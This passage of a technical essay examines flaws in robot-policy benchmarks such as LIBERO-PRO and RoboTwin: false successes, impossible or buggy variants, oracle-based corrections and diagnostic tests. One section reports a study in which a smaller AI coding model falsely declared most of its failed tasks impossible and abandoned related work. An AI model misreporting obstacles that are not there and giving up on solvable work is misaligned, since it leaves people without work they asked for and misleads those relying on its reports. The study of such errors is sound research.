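Some variants need no action. In RoboCasa's task of arranging drinkware, the software sometimes assigned the same counter as both the starting place and the destination, so the checker marked the task as complete before the robot moved. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues replaced these scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%. Such variants inflate the score more than trivial ones do, because the robot succeeds on all of them rather than at its clean success rate.

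A policy can also succeed by repeating what it learned in training while ignoring a changed instruction. Chen, Zhou and colleagues report that in a RoboTwin task that involves putting bread in a skillet, some instructions tell the robot to move the bread with its left arm, but the matching demonstrations use the right arm. The checker doesn't test which arm moved the bread, so a policy can pass by copying the demonstrations.

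The repair made the instructions match the demonstrations and added a check on the arm. π0.5's success rate fell from 42% to 35%, and the rates of three faster approximations of it fell by 10 to 15 points. Two of the approximations had outscored π0.5 before the repair, but all three scored lower than it afterward. Some of the drop may come from the new wording, so it isn't an exact measure of false successes. The mismatch was a bug, but deliberately swapping "left" and "right" in an instruction without changing the checker would create the same problem.

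False successes can hide a real weakness. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to press a bell, but the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to two centimetres. When Song and colleagues required real contact, π0.5 lost all its successes on this task, X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, and LingBot-VA kept all its successes. If a designer lowered the bell by a few millimetres, π0.5 might stop in the same place and pass both the clean and the perturbed run without touching the bell, so the measured drop would be zero.

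Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the repaired checkers rejected 10.2% of π0.5's original successes and 3.3% of LingBot-VA's. A single correction would therefore be wrong for most policies.

### Dropping variants that every policy fails

A designer without a list of impossible variants may remove every variant that no policy solves, which also removes variants that are hard but solvable.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 variants, of which 100 are impossible and 150 are hard. Each of four policies succeeds 10% of the time on the hard variants and 70% of the time on the other 750. Each policy's true success rate on the 900 solvable variants is 60%, but its measured rate across all 1,000 is 54%.

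The designer runs each of the four policies once on every variant and drops the variants that all four fail. A hard variant has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of being dropped, so this removes about 98 hard variants along with the 100 impossible ones and about 6 of the easier ones. The policies' measured success rate rises to 68%, which is 8 points too high, whereas the original score was 6 points too low.

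Running more trials would help in this example, because with 25 per policy, the policies would solve almost every hard variant at least once. But extra trials make no difference if the policies share a weakness that keeps them from ever solving a variant.

A few failed attempts can be misleading, as results on LIBERO-PRO's position changes show. In *ASPIRE* (2026), an AI coding agent writes and debugs programs that control the robot. In three independent runs of 50 test episodes per task, the programs opened the middle drawer in 0%, 100% and 0% of episodes, and put the bowl in the top drawer in 62%, 0% and 0%. A designer who had seen only the last run would have dropped both tasks.

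Pushing the plate to the stove failed in all 150 episodes. But *SCOPE* (2026) reports that on the same task, its own method succeeded in 3.3% of episodes, and the method from *ASPIRE*, run with a different language model, succeeded in 2.0%. Unless those successes were false, the task is very hard but possible.

This mistake is especially likely with LIBERO-Plus because it runs each variant only once. When *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated a policy on LIBERO-Plus, the output files contained duplicate records for 101 variants, and the results conflicted for three of them.

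### Excluding, dividing or reporting separately

A designer with independent evidence of which variants are faulty can use it in several ways. The table shows the result of each for the two policies from the first worked example, whose true success rates are 60% and 40%.

| Method | Stronger policy | Weaker policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every variant | 61.5% | 50.5% | 11 points |
| Exclude only impossible variants | 72.4% | 59.4% | 13 points |
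| Exclude only trivial variants | 47.1% | 31.4% | 16 points |
| Exclude both | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20 points |
| Divide by a perfect oracle's success rate | 72.4% | 59.4% | 13 points |

Impossible variants lower a policy's score and trivial variants raise it. Removing only one kind widens the gap between the stronger and weaker policies' scores, but it makes the stronger policy's score less accurate because the two errors had been cancelling. Designers who check only for solvability leave the trivial variants in, so they may publish scores that are too high.

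Exclusion is safest when it is based on the variant and applies equally to every policy. Excluding individual episodes is riskier because the policy's behaviour affects which ones are excluded. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines episodes in which a robot correctly placed an object in a container and the simulator then ejected it. On five RoboTwin tasks, such faults affected 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures but only 19 of its 216 successes.

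Excluding the affected episodes raised LingBot-VA's score from 83.1% to 98.0% and put it ahead of another policy, HyVLA, whose score rose from 90.0% to 95.6%. This calculation assumes that the affected episodes were as difficult as the others. The assumption seems to have been reasonable here, but the designers could confirm it only by repairing the simulator, after which LingBot-VA completed 98 of 100 new episodes and HyVLA completed 94.

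Dividing a policy's score S by the oracle's success rate corrects for impossible variants without classifying each one. If there are no trivial variants and the oracle solves exactly the solvable ones, the oracle's success rate is 1 − u, and S / (1 − u) = h. For the policy that scored 56% when 30% of variants were impossible, this gives 0.56 / 0.70 = 80%, which is its success rate on the solvable variants.

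Real oracles can fail on solvable variants or solve impossible ones. If the oracle is a clumsy script that solves only 80% of the solvable variants, its success rate is 56%, and the same policy gets a corrected score of 100%. A better policy would score above 100%. If the oracle instead solves every solvable variant and half of the impossible ones, because it knows object positions that the images don't show, the corrected score is 66%.

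An oracle can fail in scenes that are solvable. In RoboTwin's task of placing a can in a basket, the benchmark skipped 22 starting scenes because its scripted expert had failed them. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the expert's commands and stopped the simulator from throwing the can, 13 of the 22 attempts succeeded. An oracle rate based on the original failures would have counted those 13 scenes as impossible.

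*Imagining Recovery* (2026) uses oracle rates in a more limited way, to reduce the credit for successes that depend on difficult grasps. A motion planner made 900 grasp attempts, 50 for each tested combination of object and orientation. Each successful episode is then weighted in proportion to the planner's success rates for the grasps it would require, and grasps too wide for the gripper count as zero. This method multiplies by an oracle rate instead of dividing by it, so the resulting score measures something different. It shows that designers can measure rates for specific actions instead of relying on one average, although 50 attempts leave a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

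Reporting the groups separately loses the least information. A designer can publish how many variants have a demonstrated solution, how many are trivial and how many nobody has solved, along with each policy's success rate on each group. For simulator faults, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks report the number of affected episodes and the success rate without them.

A designer who doesn't know whether some variants are solvable can report the success rate as a range. In the example with 1,000 variants, about 204 had no successes. If all of them were solvable, the average success rate would be 54%, and if all were impossible, it would be 68%. The true value of 60% lies between these, and the range narrows with each unsolved variant the designer classifies.

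## Telling a hard variant from a broken one

Variants on which nearly every policy scores zero most need classifying. They may be very hard or impossible, or the benchmark's code may contain a fault. The score alone doesn't show which, but results from other policies, further training or repaired software sometimes do.

### Near-zero scores with exceptions

Under the constant timing changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, X-VLA averages 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%. The other 15 of the 17 policies complete 5% of episodes or fewer, and nine of them complete none. A designer who had tested only these 15 might have wrongly concluded that the robot couldn't do the tasks at all.

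The paper doesn't explain what those two policies do differently, but it lets each policy keep its own way of encoding commands, which may matter. If a timing change makes the arm carry out every command for longer, a policy that sends small relative movements will overshoot, while one that sends target positions may not.

When an object blocks the destination, LingBot-VA is the only exception to the low success rates in both the Spatial and Object suites. It completes every Spatial episode, while no other policy exceeds 30%. Success by one policy is weaker evidence that the task is solvable than success by two, since the perturbation may have worked differently in that policy's runs.

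In the Spatial suite, LingBot-VA completes no episodes when the part of an object used for grasping or placement changes shape, while each of the other 16 policies completes more than 60%. A zero success rate from an otherwise strong policy is therefore poor evidence that a variant is impossible.

### Ten demonstrations per task

Further training can also show that a variant was hard rather than broken. With an obstacle on the robot's path, five policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* had average success rates between 12% and 20%, including π0.5 at 19.8%. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, continuing its training on a small extra dataset of 800 perturbed runs and 800 ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. For each of ten perturbations, they had recorded ten runs on each of eight training tasks, and 160 of these 800 runs involved path obstacles.

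On the eight test tasks, which did not appear in the perturbed runs, success with path obstacles rose to 96.3%. This average covers 16 variants, because each task has one version with the obstacle present from the start and one in which it appears later. If even one variant were impossible, the average could not exceed 15/16, or 93.8%. All 16 are therefore solvable from at least some starting states using only the policy's ordinary inputs.

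The test tasks weren't completely new to the model, since the ordinary demonstrations came from all 40 LIBERO tasks. That weakens the result as evidence about learning new tasks, but not as evidence that the tasks are solvable. The 19.8% is the average from the paper's main results, so rerunning the original π0.5 alongside the fine-tuned version would confirm that both faced the same obstacles.

A policy's failure to improve with training is much weaker evidence about whether a variant is solvable. The same training raised π0.5's success under camera changes only from 8.1% to 20.8%, but Cosmos Policy completes 57.1% of those episodes without that training.

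### LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks

The changed-task variants in *LIBERO-PRO* keep a familiar scene but change the task, such as putting the cream cheese in the top drawer instead of the bowl. In the first results, from October 2025, π0.5 averaged 0.75% success. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 57.4% for a model that learned by trial and error in simulation and reasons in text before each movement. The model uses camera images and the arm's state, so many of these variants are solvable from ordinary inputs.

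The comparison between the two policies is less clear. Tang and colleagues took π0.5's score from the first version of the LIBERO-PRO paper and didn't rerun it. They say the gap arises because π0.5 tends to carry out the task it learned in each scene, while their model follows the new instruction.

A fault in the benchmark could also make a policy carry out the old task after the task has changed. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that LIBERO-PRO's software took the instruction from a filename that hadn't changed with the task. In one case, the policy received "turn on the stove" while the success checker required the stove to be off, so a policy that carried out the old task was following its instruction.

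After the repair, the same π0.5 model's score rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on the changed tasks they tested in the Spatial suite, and from 0% to 10.6% on those in the Object suite. They don't establish that the original experiments had this fault, but it seems likely because their scores before the repair are so close to 0.75%. If so, much of the gap between π0.5 and the newer model comes from the instructions.

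π0.5 still has a real weakness here. On LIBERO-Gen, a separately designed benchmark, it scores 21.2% on new combinations of familiar task elements, according to *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*. That is low, but a long way from zero.

The LIBERO-PRO software has also changed since the first results. According to LIBERO-Pro's *hf libero pro*, the description page of an installable version, anyone who copied the code before 5 November 2025 should replace two files. The stated purpose is faster and more stable parallel evaluation, so the notice doesn't show whether scores changed. A LIBERO-PRO score is therefore hard to interpret without the software version.

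Stronger evidence of solvability comes from AI models that write and debug control programs. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 80 LIBERO-PRO variants, half with changed positions and half with changed tasks. Programs written by Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, complete an average of 98.6% of episodes. The variants form eight groups of ten, and the lowest group average is 97%. One impossible variant would limit its group's average to 90%, so all 80 are solvable. Group averages of at least 97% also imply that the programs complete at least 70% of episodes on every variant.

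This settles a case from the previous section, in which an earlier set of programs failed all 150 episodes of pushing the plate to the stove after a position change. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same programming method averaged only 58.3% over the 80 variants. The programs use depth images and practise from other starting states first, so a policy with ordinary colour images may not be able to match them.

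### When a failed attempt becomes a claim of impossibility

Sun and colleagues also studied how a weaker model misjudges its own failures. They had Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, write programs for the variants, and they checked its explanations on 60 of them. On average, it declared 21 tasks impossible per run, and at least 19 of those claims were false, because another model or setup had completed the task in at least 80% of episodes.

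In one example, the gripper closed on air in front of a drawer handle. The software reported only that the gripper had closed, so the model attributed the failure to something blocking the drawer. The process that assigned the tasks then abandoned a second task with the same drawer.

On seven tasks, the model failed every test episode. When it received strategies and code sketches from Claude Opus 5.5, it completed 342 of 350. When the researchers instead removed its claims that the tasks were impossible and required it to try three different strategies, it completed 9 of 350, because it kept trying small variations of its original approach. Repeated failures by one controller are therefore weak evidence that a variant is broken, even when the controller is told to vary its method.

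False claims fell from 19.5 to 8.5 per run after the researchers added a stricter rule for which lessons the model could reuse and a log of what each action had physically done, with entries such as "no object detected between the pads". Benchmark designers could use similar logs to find out whether a planner was blocked, missed its grasp, or placed the object correctly but failed the check.

### Three combinations that defeat every policy

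Whether the combined perturbations in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are hard or broken remains unresolved. Besides the one that pairs a changed container fit with a new object colour, two others reduce the success rates of all five tested policies to between 9% and 13%. One adds mistimed arm and gripper commands to the changed fit, and the other adds both the mistimed commands and a new table texture. Each of these changes alone leaves every policy's success rate at about 70% or more.

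If the changes caused failures independently, Cosmos Policy would complete 0.875 × 0.992, or 87%, of episodes with both the changed fit and the new colour, but it completes only 12.9%. Combining a new colour with other changes isn't generally harmful. With a new colour, a new table texture and a lighting change, the five policies still complete 75% to 87% of episodes.

The five policies' scores are also unusually similar in the three combinations, which suggests a limit that doesn't depend on the policy. When a camera change is combined with a similar-looking distractor, the same policies range from 0% to 51%, as one would expect from policies with different strengths.

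A fault that left only one of the eight test tasks possible would limit the average to 12.5%, but two of the scores are slightly higher. All the scores correspond to whole numbers of successes in 240 episodes, or 30 per task, and these two correspond to 31 successes. If each task had 30 episodes, at least one of the 31 successes came from a second task, so the fault would have to allow an occasional success there.

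Another clue comes from LingBot-VA, which wasn't among the five policies in the combined tests. For the three single changes in the table, its results resemble those policies' results in the combined tests.

| Change | Five policies, this change alone | Same policies, with a second change | LingBot-VA, this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between object and container | 70–88% | 9–13%, with a new colour | 12% |
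| Object dropped on the way | 18–65% | 0–18%, with a reworded instruction | 1% |
| Destination blocked | 15–21% | 60–81%, with the arm displaced | 97% |

The last row is the strangest, because displacing the arm shouldn't make a blocked destination easier to use. In the first row, LingBot-VA's 12% is the average of 48.3% in the Goal suite and zero in the other three. It would get these scores if it almost always completed one of the two Goal tasks and never completed the other seven test tasks.

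All three rows would fit if LingBot-VA's runs and the combined runs used one version of the perturbations and the other single-change runs used a different one. The designers corrected variants during six rounds of review, so more than one version probably existed. This explanation is an inference from published averages, and the paper reports no such mix-up. LingBot-VA may instead have unusual strengths and weaknesses.

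If the explanation is right, LingBot-VA's success with blocked destinations is weak evidence about the variants that the other 16 policies failed. The version of the changed fit used in the combinations would also be suspect, because LingBot-VA completes 88% to 100% of episodes in each suite when only an object's size or proportions change.

The human review doesn't seem to have covered the combinations of changes. The 335 reviewed variants match eight tasks times 42 single changes, minus one pairing the designers excluded. The 20 combinations would add up to 160 more variants, and the paper doesn't mention reviewing them. Results for each task would show whether one task accounts for nearly all the successes, and an oracle run would show whether the other tasks are physically possible.

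### Faults in other benchmarks

Software faults are common enough to be a plausible explanation when a policy fails on a variant. In LIBERO-Plus, Chen, Zhou and colleagues found instructions that ended with stray technical labels, and cases where the policy received the prompt that the designers had written to tell a language model how to reword the instruction. Failure on such a variant is weak evidence of how well the policy handles ordinary paraphrases.

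Other faults make it harder to investigate why an episode failed. In RoboTwin, the same random seed can put clutter in different places depending on how many episodes the program has already run, so a designer who reruns a failed episode may see a different scene. In some RoboCasa tasks, the checker can mark a saved successful state as failed when it is reloaded, because the checker still uses target positions from another scene.

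Checkers can also impose conditions that the instruction leaves out. In RoboTwin's shoe-placing task, π0.5 failed some episodes because the toe pointed the wrong way, although the instruction required only that the shoe be on the mat. Accepting both directions raised its success rate from 65% to 74%. Song and colleagues found a similar case in which the checker rejected a stapler on its mat because of its angle. Overall, they found checker defects in 25 RoboTwin tasks.

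Audits of a whole benchmark can miss individual tasks with the wrong instruction or goal. Jiang and colleagues report that RoboTwin 2.0 fails fewer of their four diagnostics than LIBERO does, but a benchmark can do well on those diagnostics and still contain such tasks.

### Which test to run first

A designer with a near-zero score can run five tests, roughly in order of cost. Most of them are informative mainly when they succeed.

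| Test | Outcome | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each task | Failures concentrated in some tasks | An equal effect on every task |
| | Failures spread evenly | A fault confined to one or two tasks |
| Replay of a successful run | Success | An unreachable goal, too little time, or a checker that rejects the result |
| | Failure | That the old commands still work |
| Oracle | Success | Physical impossibility, even if the task needs a new motion |
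| | Failure | Nothing by itself |
| Person with only the policy's inputs | Success | Missing information |
| | Failure | Nothing by itself |
| Brief fine-tuning | Success | Inputs or commands that are inadequate for this kind of policy |
| | Failure | Nothing by itself |

Designers can usually compare **results for each task** without running new episodes. If one task works and seven don't, they can compare the tasks' instructions, starting scenes and goals. Chen, Zhou and colleagues plot each object's recorded path against the region that the checker accepts, which makes it easy to spot an object that starts in mid-air or stops just outside the region. They watch videos only when a plot looks wrong, because recording video of every episode raises the time per episode from 86 to 160 seconds. Even if failures are spread evenly across tasks, the benchmark may still be broken, because a fault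 in shared code can affect every task.

Replay is especially useful for the unresolved combinations. The designer would take the commands from a run that succeeded with the changed fit and send them to the robot again with the new colour added. The colour shouldn't affect the physics, so nearly every replay should succeed. If the replays fail, but control replays of the same commands without the new colour succeed, the combination has probably changed something other than the colour, and the variant is broken.

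An oracle is necessary when the task requires a new motion, such as when an obstacle blocks the old path. If the oracle fails, the reason may be in its log. If the gripper closes beside the handle, the script needs to be improved. If the object sits correctly in its container but still fails the check, the checker is probably wrong. Successes also need a quick look at the final scene, because a checker can accept an unfinished task.

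A person can test whether the images and the instruction contain enough information by attempting the perturbed task with only the policy's inputs. Failure points to missing information only if the same person succeeds both on the clean task with the policy's images and on the perturbed task with a full view of the scene.

**Brief fine-tuning** comes last partly because it needs demonstrations, which an oracle or a person must usually provide. It can show that a policy with the original inputs and commands can learn the variant. The designer should test the fine-tuned policy from new starting states, and preferably on other tasks, to check that it hasn't memorised the demonstrated motion. Training on a faulty variant can also teach a policy to exploit the fault, so the designer should fix known faults first.

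*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robot agents, recommends checking separately for unstable geometry, infeasible goals, and invalid success signals because each needs a different repair. The designer has to change the scene to fix unstable geometry, the task to fix an infeasible goal, and the checker to fix an invalid success signal. After any of these repairs, the designer has to rerun the policies, unless only the checker has changed and the recorded episodes contain enough information to score them again.

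Some variants will fail every test without revealing a fault. Calling them impossible requires positive evidence, such as an object wider than the gripper can open, or two possible targets that the policy can't distinguish using its inputs. Without such evidence, they should stay in the unresolved group.
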